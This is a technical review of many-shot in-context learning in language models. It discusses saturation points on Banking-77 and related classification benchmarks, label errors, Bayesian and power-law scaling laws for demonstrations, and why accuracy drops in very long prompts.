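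Unconstrained decoding may explain why Llama-3.1's accuracy was lower, but it probably doesn't explain why its plateau came later. When Bertsch and colleagues ran the Llama-2 models without constrained decoding, accuracy on Banking-77 seemed to level off slightly earlier, which they suspected was because of the specialised language in the banking labels. If unconstrained decoding affects Llama-3.1 in the same way, it would make the plateau come earlier.

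The missing prompt sizes are therefore enough to explain the gap. Some papers also use "saturation" more loosely. Xiao and colleagues write that accuracy on the five datasets saturates at 90,000 tokens (2,400 to 3,450 demonstrations). Their main comparison uses Llama-2 at 30,000 tokens and Llama-3.1 at 90,000, so it can't show where either model's curve flattened.

Upasani and colleagues suggest that accuracy levels off because, once there are enough demonstrations to identify the pattern, further ones mostly repeat what attention's weighted sum already contains. This would predict saturation after fewer demonstrations when the demonstrations are more alike. They offer the explanation as a hypothesis and did not measure the attention weights.

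### Does a stronger model level off sooner?

In 2024 runs by Bertsch and colleagues, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early on Clinic-150, presumably because stronger models start closer to the maximum. The models kept producing fewer invalid labels after accuracy stopped rising, so valid but wrong labels must have replaced most of those late invalid ones, unless new errors elsewhere cancelled the gains. Newer models may level off at a different point.

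*Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* reports that GPT-4o was 80.8% accurate on Banking-77 with one example per label, compared with 30.2% for Llama2-32k. With three examples per label, GPT-4o reached 81.2%, and its accuracy fell after that. Upasani and colleagues saw a milder version of the same difference between two instruction-tuned Llama models. The 70-billion-parameter model was ahead at small and moderate prompt sizes, and the 8-billion-parameter model caught up as the prompts grew.

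Size alone doesn't predict the saturation point, however. Applying the 95% rule to Zou and colleagues' averages for the five similar-example tasks gives the following result for their 12 models:

| Prompt length at saturation | Models |
|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | Mistral-Nemo, Mistral-Large, Phi-3-Small, Phi-3-Medium, Jamba-1.5-Mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 32,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-72B, Phi-3-Mini |
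| 64,000 tokens | GLM-4-9B |

Mistral-Large, with 123 billion weights, saturates at the same length as Phi-3-Small, with seven billion. The small and large Llama models also match each other, as do the two Qwen2 models. Training may matter more than size, but the tested lengths double at each step, so they would not show a difference smaller than a factor of two. Some models also saturate early because they do worse on long prompts. Their best score comes early, and the 95% rule measures saturation against that score. Mistral-Large, for example, lost more than 17 points between its best length and 128,000 tokens.

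Most of these models level off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, close to the 10,000 to 22,000 that Llama2-80k needed on the four datasets with many labels. The comparison is rough because Zou and colleagues include tasks with much longer demonstrations in their average and score classification by macro-F1.

### Do wrong labels set the limit on Banking-77?

Accuracy can also level off because the remaining errors are in the dataset's labels. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, searched the training set for wrong labels after their classifier did unexpectedly badly on several intents. For example, "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" is labeled "lost or stolen card".

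Ying and Thomas used two automatic methods to find possible labeling errors. The first, confident learning, trains a classifier on part of the data, applies it to the rest and flags labels that conflict with its predictions. It flagged 965 utterances. The second flagged 590 utterances that were nearly identical in meaning to another utterance with a different label. Both methods flagged 127 of the same utterances, so the total was 1,428, or 14% of the 10,003 training examples. Removing all of these raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 92.4%.

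Both figures probably overstate the problem. Nobody checked all the flagged utterances by hand, and where both methods flagged the same one, they agreed on the correct label in only 80 of 127 cases. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check labels that confident learning had flagged in ten widely used test sets, and only 51% of those labels were wrong. If the same share of the labels flagged by each method were wrong, the error rate in the Banking-77 training set would be about 7%. The accuracy gain is also partly circular, because Ying and Thomas flagged utterances with one type of classifier and then measured the improvement with the same type. Removing correct but difficult examples would therefore also have raised the score.

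Measured accuracy depends on the test labels too. If a share e of them is wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy is a will score about

measured accuracy ≈ a(1 − e)

because it loses credit for its correct answers on the mislabelled items. (It occasionally gains credit by making the same mistake as the dataset, but with 77 labels this is rare.) If the test set had the same error rate as the training set, a perfect model would score 86% with 14% wrong labels and 93% with 7%. Llama2-80k's best score of 88.1% would then be above the ceiling in the first case and equivalent to a true accuracy of about 95% in the second.

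Retrieval selection gives a better idea of the ceiling. When Bertsch and colleagues chose the most similar demonstrations for each test item, all five of their main models reached 93 to 94% on the same 250 Banking-77 items, so label errors can't explain why random selection stays at 88%. More than 6% of the test labels could still be wrong, because errors need not be random. If the dataset consistently gives a certain kind of question the wrong label, similar demonstrations will carry the same wrong label, and a model that copies it will be marked correct.

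Random errors in the test labels also don't change the saturation point. Errors at rate e multiply every accuracy on the curve by 1 − e. This lowers the best accuracy and the 95% line by the same proportion, so the curve still crosses the line at the same number of demonstrations.

Errors among the demonstrations, by contrast, can mislead the model. At an error rate of 7 to 14%, a prompt with 750 demonstrations would contain roughly 50 to 110 wrong labels. The model might need more correct examples to outweigh them, which would raise the saturation point. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with demonstrations from the 8,575 utterances that Ying and Thomas kept and the same test set.

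## Does the curve follow a formula?

A formula that fits the start of a curve could show whether a longer prompt is worth its cost before anyone collects the extra labels. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four candidate formulas. All four describe the probability that a model gives to the right answer after n demonstrations, not its accuracy.

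### The four laws

We write that probability as p(n). Three of the laws describe its negative logarithm, ℓ(n) = −ln p(n). ℓ(n) is 0 when p(n) is 1, 0.69 when p(n) is 0.5, and 2.3 when p(n) is 0.1. The Bayesian law gives p(n) directly.

| Law | Formula | With no demonstrations | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | ℓ(n) = C·n^(−α) + F | ℓ is infinite, so p is 0 | ℓ falls towards F |
| Bounded power | ℓ(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + F | ℓ = C + F | ℓ falls towards F |
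| Logistic | ℓ(n) = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + F | ℓ = C + F | ℓ falls towards F |
| Bayesian | p(n) = Σ ρₘPₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘPₘ^(Kn) | p is the average of the Pₘ, weighted by ρₘ | p rises towards the highest Pₘ |

F is the floor, so e^(−F) is the highest probability the model can reach. C sets the size of the fall, α sets its speed, and n_c is the number of demonstrations around which the curve bends. Arora and colleagues' summary of the laws prints the logistic exponent as −α, which would make ℓ rise. In the version they fitted, ℓ falls, as it does here. In the Bayesian law, ρₘ is the prior probability of task m, Pₘ is the probability of the right answer under that task, and K is an efficiency coefficient. The sums run over all the tasks.

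For large n, the first three laws are almost identical because the distance to the floor shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). If α is 0.5, halving that distance always takes four times as many demonstrations. Under the Bayesian law, each demonstration eventually removes a constant fraction of the remaining distance, so halving it takes a fixed number of extra demonstrations. The first three laws therefore predict that small gains will continue over a much longer range of n than the Bayesian law does.

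### Where the Bayesian law comes from

The first three laws are curves that seemed likely to fit. The Bayesian law follows from an assumption about how in-context learning works, namely that the model starts out unsure which of several tasks the prompt contains and uses the demonstrations to find out. The derivation has five steps:

1. Before the first demonstration, task m has prior probability ρₘ.
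2. If m is the real task, each demonstration's output had probability Pₘ.
3. By Bayes' rule, a demonstration multiplies the weight of each task by Pₘ. Dividing by the total then makes the weights sum to one again.
4. After n identical demonstrations, the weight of task m is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ.
5. The probability of the next right answer is the average of the Pₘ under these weights, or Σ ρₘPₘ^(n+1) / Σ ρₘPₘⁿ.

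Arora and colleagues then replace n with Kn, because a long or informative example may count as more than one update and an uninformative one as less than one.

In an example with two tasks and an efficiency of 1, the right task has a prior of 0.01 and assigns each correct answer a probability of 0.9, while the wrong task assigns it 0.5.

| Demonstrations | Weight on the right task | Probability of the next right answer |
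|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The odds on the right task start at 1 to 99, and each demonstration multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. They become even after ln 99 / ln 1.8 = 7.8 demonstrations, which is why the probability hardly moves at first and then climbs quickly. A prior a hundred times smaller would delay that point by only about eight demonstrations. How well the examples distinguish the tasks matters much more. If the right task gave correct answers a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.9, the odds would take 48 demonstrations to become even.

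The same arithmetic can express the value of prior knowledge in demonstrations. An instruction that raised the prior from 0.01 to 0.5 would be worth 7.8 demonstrations. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) calculate this value for the best possible learner on a regression problem with five unknown coefficients. A precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description belongs to another task, its value drops to 4.7, because the learner can't yet tell whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations the learner can tell, and the same description is worth 83.5 further demonstrations. Without step-by-step reasoning, the language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far less use of precise descriptions than this learner would.

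### How well the laws fit

Arora and colleagues first tested the laws on small models with the GPT-2 architecture, which they trained from scratch. The training text came in equal shares from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols according to an unseen state. Each demonstration was a string of 3 to 10 symbols from one of these processes, and they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of the next string.

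The error of a fit is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed probabilities, divided by the average observed probability. The table shows this error for each law when fitted to the whole curve, and when fitted to the first part and used to predict the rest. The figures for 10%, 20% and 50% are averages of the paper's results for five model depths.

| Law | Whole curve | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% |
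|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

The laws perform almost equally well on whole curves. The Bayesian law predicts best from the first 5% of points, but the power law does about as well from the first 10%, and the choice of law makes little difference from 20% onwards.

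The Bayesian law's lead at 5% is weaker evidence for Bayes' rule than it seems. These models could hold at most about 90 to 260 demonstrations, depending on length, so the first 5% is only about 5 to 13 points. With so few points, a law with more free parameters can easily fit noise. The bounded and logistic laws have four parameters for each of the five processes, and the power law has three. The Bayesian law also has three, plus a shared K, but only because Arora and colleagues constrained many of its probabilities to be equal. When they left all 31 parameters free, it extrapolated worse than any other law, with an error of 0.182.

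The Bayesian law does have interpretable parameters, and the researchers could check some of them here. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be when the five processes supply equal shares of the training text. K also grew with the length of the demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues tested seven real models, all instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Two of the datasets measure capabilities. In CREAK, the model judges whether a factual claim is true or false, and in LogiQA, it answers multiple-choice questions that require logical reasoning about a passage. The researchers filled context windows of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens and discarded the last 10%, where many models got worse.

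Again, the four laws fit about equally well. Averaged over the seven models, the error on CREAK is 0.070 for the Bayesian law and about 0.068 for the other three. On LogiQA, all four have an error of about 0.12. These are fits to whole curves, so they don't show whether the advantage at 5% carries over to real models. The fitted efficiency, K, is also hard to interpret. On LogiQA, it was 46 times higher for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than for the base version, but on CREAK it was lower. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models are compatible with the Bayesian account, but they don't claim to have proved it, since non-Bayesian laws fit equally well.

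Researchers still use power laws as a default. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested a video model that had to apply a colour transformation after seeing a few examples. A power law fitted to the model's error explained 86% of the variance. On some of their reasoning tasks, the error fell and then rose again, which a power law can't reproduce.

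### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

In the two-task example, 85% of the total rise happens over two doublings, from 5 to 20 demonstrations. Changing K only moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, so that share of the rise still takes two doublings. Llama2-80k, by contrast, was still improving on Banking-77 after more than seven doublings from 10 demonstrations.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, changed the law so that later demonstrations add less evidence:

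log-odds of the right task = b + γn^(1−β)

Here b is the log-odds before any demonstration, γ is the evidence from the first one, and β is the discount. With β = 0, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With β = 0.5, the two-task example reaches even odds after 61 demonstrations instead of 8, and 99.9% certainty after about 380 instead of 20. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative after the researchers had swapped the labels' meanings. The law described that curve well too. But it models learning as a choice between two possibilities, the new meanings or anything else, and a task with 77 intents is harder to reduce to two possibilities.

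*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same form directly to accuracy, on a task where the model must infer the structure of a graph from its context. It also ties b to complexity, so a more complicated hypothesis starts with lower odds and needs more context to overtake the alternatives.

Coin flips allow a stricter test of whether models follow Bayes' rule, because the exact answer is known. After h heads in t flips, with no initial preference, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(t + 2). In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule but gave older flips less weight. Such a discount limits how much a model can learn from a long prompt. If each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by 0.95, a thousand flips would count for no more than 20 flips at full weight. However,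 Gupta and colleagues estimated the discount on sequences in which the coin's bias changed halfway, so it was sensible to give older flips less weight.

Models also err in different directions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 100 flips of coins with a fixed bias. Small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A law fitted to one model may therefore fit another poorly.

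### Why accuracy can have a different shape

A model gets a test item right whenever the correct label has the highest probability, even by a small margin. In the two-task example with two possible answers, the correct answer starts at 0.504 and the other at 0.496, so accuracy would be 100% throughout while the correct answer's probability rose from 0.50 to 0.90. If the wrong task gave the correct answer a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, accuracy would be zero up to three demonstrations and 100% from the fourth.

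Real accuracy curves are smoother because they average over many items, and the model's answer changes at a different number of demonstrations for each item. The shape of the curve depends on how those numbers are distributed, which none of the four laws describes. The number of labels also matters. With 77 labels, the model can answer correctly while giving the correct label a probability of only 0.1, as long as every other label has a lower probability.

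In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), accuracy on bit-string puzzles rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, up to 128. Accuracy on Banking-77 doesn't follow such a line. It was 56.4% at 100 demonstrations, 80.0% at 500 and 88.0% at 1,750. A line through the first two points predicts 98% at 1,750. A power law for the error rate, fitted to the same two points with a floor of zero, predicts 89%, which differs from the measured accuracy by less than the standard error.

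This is a weak test, because the three measurements come from two different models. A power law with an adjustable floor has three free parameters and could pass through all three points exactly, so its fit would be no better evidence. Telling the laws apart on this dataset would require measurements at many more prompt sizes, and preferably the probabilities the models assign to their answers.

### One law for 77 labels

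The derivation assumes that all demonstrations are identical, so each one shifts the weights by the same factor. This simplification is tolerable for a true-or-false task, but in a Banking-77 prompt, an example of "card not working" provides little information about how to label a failed top-up.

The efficiency coefficient can account for part of this. If only examples with the right label counted, K would be 1/77 and the curve would just stretch. But K can't account for the differences between labels. Suppose all 77 labels are equally common and the two-task example applies to each one separately. A prompt of 616 random demonstrations contains eight examples per label on average, for which the law gives a probability of 0.71. About a tenth of the labels would have four examples or fewer and a probability of 0.54 or less, while another tenth would have at least twelve and a probability of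 0.87 or more. The measured curve is an average over all the labels and rises more gradually than the curve for any single label.

The law also does not account for learning the borders between near-duplicate intents, because it treats Pₘ as fixed and known from the start. It assumes that the prompt only helps the model recognise a task it could already do.

### Comparison with the best possible learner

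Even a perfect learner gains less from the thousandth example than from the tenth, so a flattening curve doesn't by itself mean that a model uses demonstrations badly. To separate this expected flattening from poor use of demonstrations, Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, built a problem for which they could compute the best possible predictions. Small GPT-2-style models received noisy points on a curve, a sum of sines and cosines of up to ten frequencies, and had to predict the next point. The best possible learner considers every possible number of frequencies and weights each by its probability given the points so far.

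For modest accuracy targets, which took 19 demonstrations on average, the trained models needed at most about 10% more demonstrations than this learner. For the most demanding targets, they needed about 45% more. Their error kept falling throughout, so an ordinary learning curve would not have shown the growing inefficiency. The models had trained on prompts of up to 50 demonstrations and were tested with up to 100, but that explains only part of the inefficiency, which had already appeared before 50.

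Joo and Klabjan explain the pattern by splitting the error into the error of the best possible learner, which falls as demonstrations accumulate, and the model's excess error, which they assume never drops below some positive value. As the best learner's error shrinks, the model needs more and more demonstrations to make up for its excess error. In the following example, the best learner's error with n demonstrations is 1/√n and the model's excess error is a constant 0.02.

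| Target error | Demonstrations for the best learner | Demonstrations for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 156 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1,111 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | out of reach |

The argument depends entirely on the assumption that the excess never vanishes. Joo and Klabjan regard the excess as a property of in-context learning itself. In their experiments, larger models and longer training prompts reduced it, but adding more demonstrations still didn't remove it.

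*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the error in much the same way, but proves an upper limit on the model's part that shrinks as the number and length of its training prompts grow. More training can therefore make this part of the error small, although whatever remains when training ends stays with the model. The proof covers a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal weight, which real language models don't do.

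Wakayama and Suzuki also separate the best learner's uncertainty about which type of task the prompt contains, which disappears exponentially fast, from its uncertainty about the particular function, which falls more slowly, at a rate that depends on how hard the function is to learn. Arora and colleagues' law describes the fast part. The long rise in accuracy on Banking-77 looks more like the slower part, since a model that has recognised that the task is to sort bank queries still has to learn the boundaries between 77 intents.

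Full-size language models can also come close to the best possible learner, at least in short prompts. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 points from random functions. They compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian-process regression, which makes the best possible predictions when it knows how the functions were generated. The models' errors generally approached the regression's as the number of points grew. Joo and Klabjan's small models also stayed close to the best possible learner with this few points, so the result doesn't show what happens with a thousand. Nobody can run the same comparison on Banking-77, because the best possible learner would need to know the true distribution of customers' questions and their labels.

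## When do more demonstrations lower accuracy, and do newer models still show it?

Some language models lose accuracy on Banking-77 before the prompt reaches 14,000 tokens. Others lose it only near the end of a 128,000-token window, and some keep improving throughout. Almost all of this evidence comes from models released in 2024. Nobody appears to have published accuracy by prompt length on these datasets for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether they also lose accuracy.

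### Falls in short prompts

The earliest drops in accuracy come from LongICLBench, the benchmark in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*. It has six datasets with 28 to 174 labels. For each dataset, the researchers built five prompts, which had from one to five examples of each label, and tested models on 500 items spread evenly over the labels. The table shows percent accuracy on Banking-77 for the four closed models and the three best open ones, which are all base models.

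| Model | 77 shots (2,000 tokens) | 154 shots (4,000) | 231 shots (7,000) | 308 shots (9,000) | 385 shots (14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 73.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 43.8 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama2-32k | 30.2 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 21.6 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |
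| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 43.6 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 64.0 |

Claude 3 Opus ended 37 points below its best score, Gemini 1.5 Pro 12 points and GPT-4o 10 points. The standard error of a score near 75% on 500 items is 1.9 points, so the choice of test items can't explain falls of this size. A bad set of examples can't be the whole explanation either, because every model received the same examples and GPT-4-turbo improved with them. The models also had enough space, since the longest prompt took up about a tenth of GPT-4o's context window and a smaller share of Claude 3 Opus's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

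Some weaker open models failed completely. Yi-6B-200K, which has a 200,000-token window, scored 25.8% with one example per label and 0% with two, so it must have stopped giving valid labels or kept giving the same few wrong ones.

The other datasets are harder. In TacRED and DialogRE, the model names the relation between two people or things mentioned in a news text or a television dialogue. GPT-4-turbo's F1 score rose from 74.4 to 84.2 on TacRED and from 42.9 to 57.7 on DialogRE. Claude 3 Opus peaked with two examples per label on both datasets. Its score peaked at 74.1 and ended at 44.3 on TacRED, and peaked at 30.3 and ended at 0 on DialogRE.

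In Discovery, the model must choose which of 174 linking words or phrases joins two sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 14.0% with one example per label to 2.8% with five. No other model ever exceeded 2.8%, and guessing would give 0.6%. A fine-tuned BERT reaches 87%, but the dataset offers at least 10,000 examples per label for fine-tuning, while the longest prompt contains five.

### Falls near the end of the window

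Zou and colleagues tested much longer prompts. The table gives their 12 models' average scores on the five similar-sample tasks, where a model does well by using the few demonstrations most like the test item. The tasks are Banking-77, Clinic-150, TREC with its fine labels, DialogRE, and naming a shape from the code that draws it.

| Model | 1k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | Fall from best to 128k |
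|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 31.6 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 72.9 | none |
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 65.3 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 30.2 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 65.5 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 1.8 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 32.1 | 60.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 33.4 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 3.8 |
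| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.6 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 48.7 | 8.6 |
| Phi-3-Small | 31.5 | 54.3 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 49.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 66.1 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 12.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 31.7 | 49.8 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 45.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large | 49.2 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 61.9 | 17.6 |

Llama-3.1-70B scored about the same at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000. Every model still scored higher at 128,000 tokens than at 1,000. Each task had at most 200 test items, so drops of one or two points, such as Gemini's, may be noise.

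Repeated demonstrations could have contributed to the drops in accuracy. When a dataset ran out of training examples, Zou and colleagues repeated them to fill the context window. A 128,000-token prompt holds 6,272 TREC demonstrations, but TREC has only 5,452 training questions, so at least 820 were repeats. Repeats can't be the main cause, because Qwen2-72B received them too and its accuracy didn't fall.

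The large open models were also run in quantised form, with their weights stored at lower precision to save memory. The quantised versions of both Llama models scored slightly lower than the full-precision versions but followed the same trend. Qwen2-72B was also quantised, and its score did not fall.

Upasani and colleagues found a similar fall only on Banking-77. Llama-3.3-70B lost accuracy at 5,390 demonstrations, the most that fit in its context window, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was still improving. They graph the drop but don't state its size, so it's hard to tell whether it exceeds the variation from reordering the demonstrations.

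### Do the studies really conflict?

Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant fall in accuracy on any dataset in their analysis. In response to LongICLBench, they argued that the tasks on which long prompts fail also go wrong with short ones. In their own tests, accuracy on TacRED fell between one and ten demonstrations. Accuracy on Discovery was near zero at every length and fell between five and ten demonstrations. They therefore left such tasks out of their analysis. They also pointed out that both studies found accuracy improves with longer prompts on Banking-77, the only dataset the studies share.

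The reply is convincing for Discovery, where accuracy was very low to begin with. It doesn't explain the result for Claude 3 Opus, whose accuracy on Banking-77 was 60% with one example per label and fell by more than half with more examples. A study that excludes tasks where accuracy falls early is also less likely to find falls of any kind.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from prompt length, since the two studies agree up to 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues gave Llama2-80k at most about 48,000 tokens. Their largest prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B held 3,000 Clinic-150 demonstrations, or about 67,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, none of the 12 models Zou and colleagues tested scored more than 2.3 points below its best, and the large drops came in longer prompts.

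In HELMET, which uses numbered labels, Yen and colleagues tested models on the same five datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used. The scores are averages over the five, and all the models below are instruction-tuned.

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 59.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 63.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
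| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.2 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 81.0 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 70.8 | 57.2 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 79.8 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 64,000 tokens and then fell 28 points, so Bertsch and colleagues' prompts stopped just short of the lengths where it fell. LongICLBench's prompts were also too short to show a drop, since GPT-4-turbo was still improving at 14,000 tokens. In HELMET, GPT-4 (presumably the same turbo version, since earlier versions had shorter windows) improved up to 16,000 tokens and then dropped from 82.0% to 46.0%.

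The Llama-2 models followed the same upward trend without constrained decoding, so constrained decoding can't explain why accuracy rose in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments. But free decoding allows collapses like Yi's, and it makes scores depend heavily on how the researchers ask for the answer.

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) ran the HELMET tasks with each model's chat format and an instruction to reason before answering. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.0% across prompt lengths, whereas Yen and colleagues measured 71 to 84% for the same model. In a separate test, Whitecross and Rahimi found that models copy information from the prompt less reliably after reasoning for a while. When labels are numbers, a model that copies the wrong number gets the item wrong even if it understood the question. Unless a study reports invalid answers separately, falling accuracy may therefore reflect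 answers in the wrong form rather than worse classification.

Accuracy fell as demonstrations were added for both base models, such as Yi, and instruction-tuned models, such as Claude 3 Opus. Yen and colleagues suspect that heavy instruction tuning harms in-context learning, because many open models do better than closed ones on these tasks but worse on most others. But accuracy rose or stayed level for most of the 22 instruction-tuned models in their main results. The two versions of GPT-4o, released three months apart, differ by 38 points at 128,000 tokens, so a model's name doesn't reliably predict whether its accuracy will fall.

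Task difficulty explains the near-zero scores on LongICLBench's hardest tasks, but not the opposite results that two models got on the same data. GPT-4-turbo improved on Banking-77, TacRED and DialogRE with the same examples that Claude 3 Opus failed on.

The choice of benchmark also matters near the end of the window. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B lost 13 points in Zou and colleagues' test and only 0.2 in HELMET. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo lost accuracy in the first and gained it in the second. Nobody has changed the differences between the two tests one at a time, but several could matter:

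- Zou and colleagues' average includes DialogRE and the shape task, and they score classification by macro-F1.
- Numbered labels tell the model nothing in advance, so extra demonstrations may keep helping for longer in HELMET.
- Yen and colleagues measure length in Llama-2 tokens. Llama 3.1 splits the same text into fewer tokens, so their longest prompts probably leave part of its window empty, while Zou and colleagues' fill it.

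If the last difference matters most, some of the drops in accuracy in Zou and colleagues' test come from using the end of the context window. That would also fit the drop Upasani and colleagues saw in Llama-3.3-70B at its limit, since the same model was 77.8% accurate in HELMET at 128,000 tokens, slightly better than at 32,000.

### Too little training on long inputs?

Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1's accuracy falls at 128,000 tokens because its instruction tuning included few inputs of that length. The long examples it was tuned on averaged about 38,000 tokens. GLM-4-9B had similar training, but its developers chose the lengths of the long examples more carefully. It was the only one of the 12 models that still improved at 128,000 tokens.

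Llama-3.1-70B's other results support the idea that it handles very long inputs badly in general. On tasks such as mathematics problems and summarisation, its average score fell from 54.4 at 64,000 tokens to 18.6 at 128,000. The model got stuck repeating itself and made arithmetic mistakes that it didn't make in shorter prompts. Qwen2-72B stayed at 48 on the same tasks.

However, training length alone doesn't predict which models lose accuracy. Qwen2 trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and its developers then extended the window to 128,000 by rescaling how the model represents positions. Its accuracy barely fell, while Mistral-Large, which trained with a 128,000-token window, lost the most. Zou and colleagues wonder whether Qwen2 uses the extra demonstrations or ignores them. Qwen2-72B gained only one point when the prompt grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is compatible with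 either.

Both Qwen2.5-1M models accept a million tokens, yet in HELMET the smaller one lost at least 23 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while the larger one gained 11. This difference makes it harder to attribute the loss to a general lack of long training inputs, which would probably have affected both models more similarly.

A controlled experiment also suggests that long training documents do little for many-shot classification. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) continued training two versions of Qwen2.5-3B on six billion tokens of long documents. One version received randomly selected documents, and the other received documents in which many words become much easier to predict when the model can see distant text. At 128,000 tokens, the second version scored 21 points higher on HELMET's recall tasks, which require the model to find a particular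 item in the prompt, but only about two points higher on the many-shot classification tasks.

Jia and colleagues changed the documents used before instruction tuning, so they didn't test the stage that Zou and colleagues suspect of lowering accuracy. Training on long prompts made of demonstrations may help more, as it did for the much smaller EvaLM on TREC, but nobody has repeated that experiment on the larger models whose accuracy falls as demonstrations are added.

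### Competition for attention

Upasani and colleagues suggest that accuracy can also fall because the demonstrations in a longer prompt share a fixed total of attention, so the useful ones may lose influence.

Competition for attention alone isn't enough to lower accuracy when demonstrations are random. Suppose all 77 labels in Banking-77 are equally common, and each demonstration with the test item's label gets 100 times as much attention as any other. For every matching demonstration there are 76 others, so the matching ones together receive 100/(100 + 76), or 57%, of the attention. With 770 demonstrations, ten match and each gets 5.7%. With 5,390, 70 match and each gets only 0.8%, but together they still receive 57%.

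For accuracy to fall, the model must also become worse at telling useful demonstrations from useless ones, for instance because it compares distant text less accurately. In that case, the explanation would again be training. Competition could lower accuracy more on its own if the prompt started with the most similar demonstrations, because the extra ones would then be less and less relevant.

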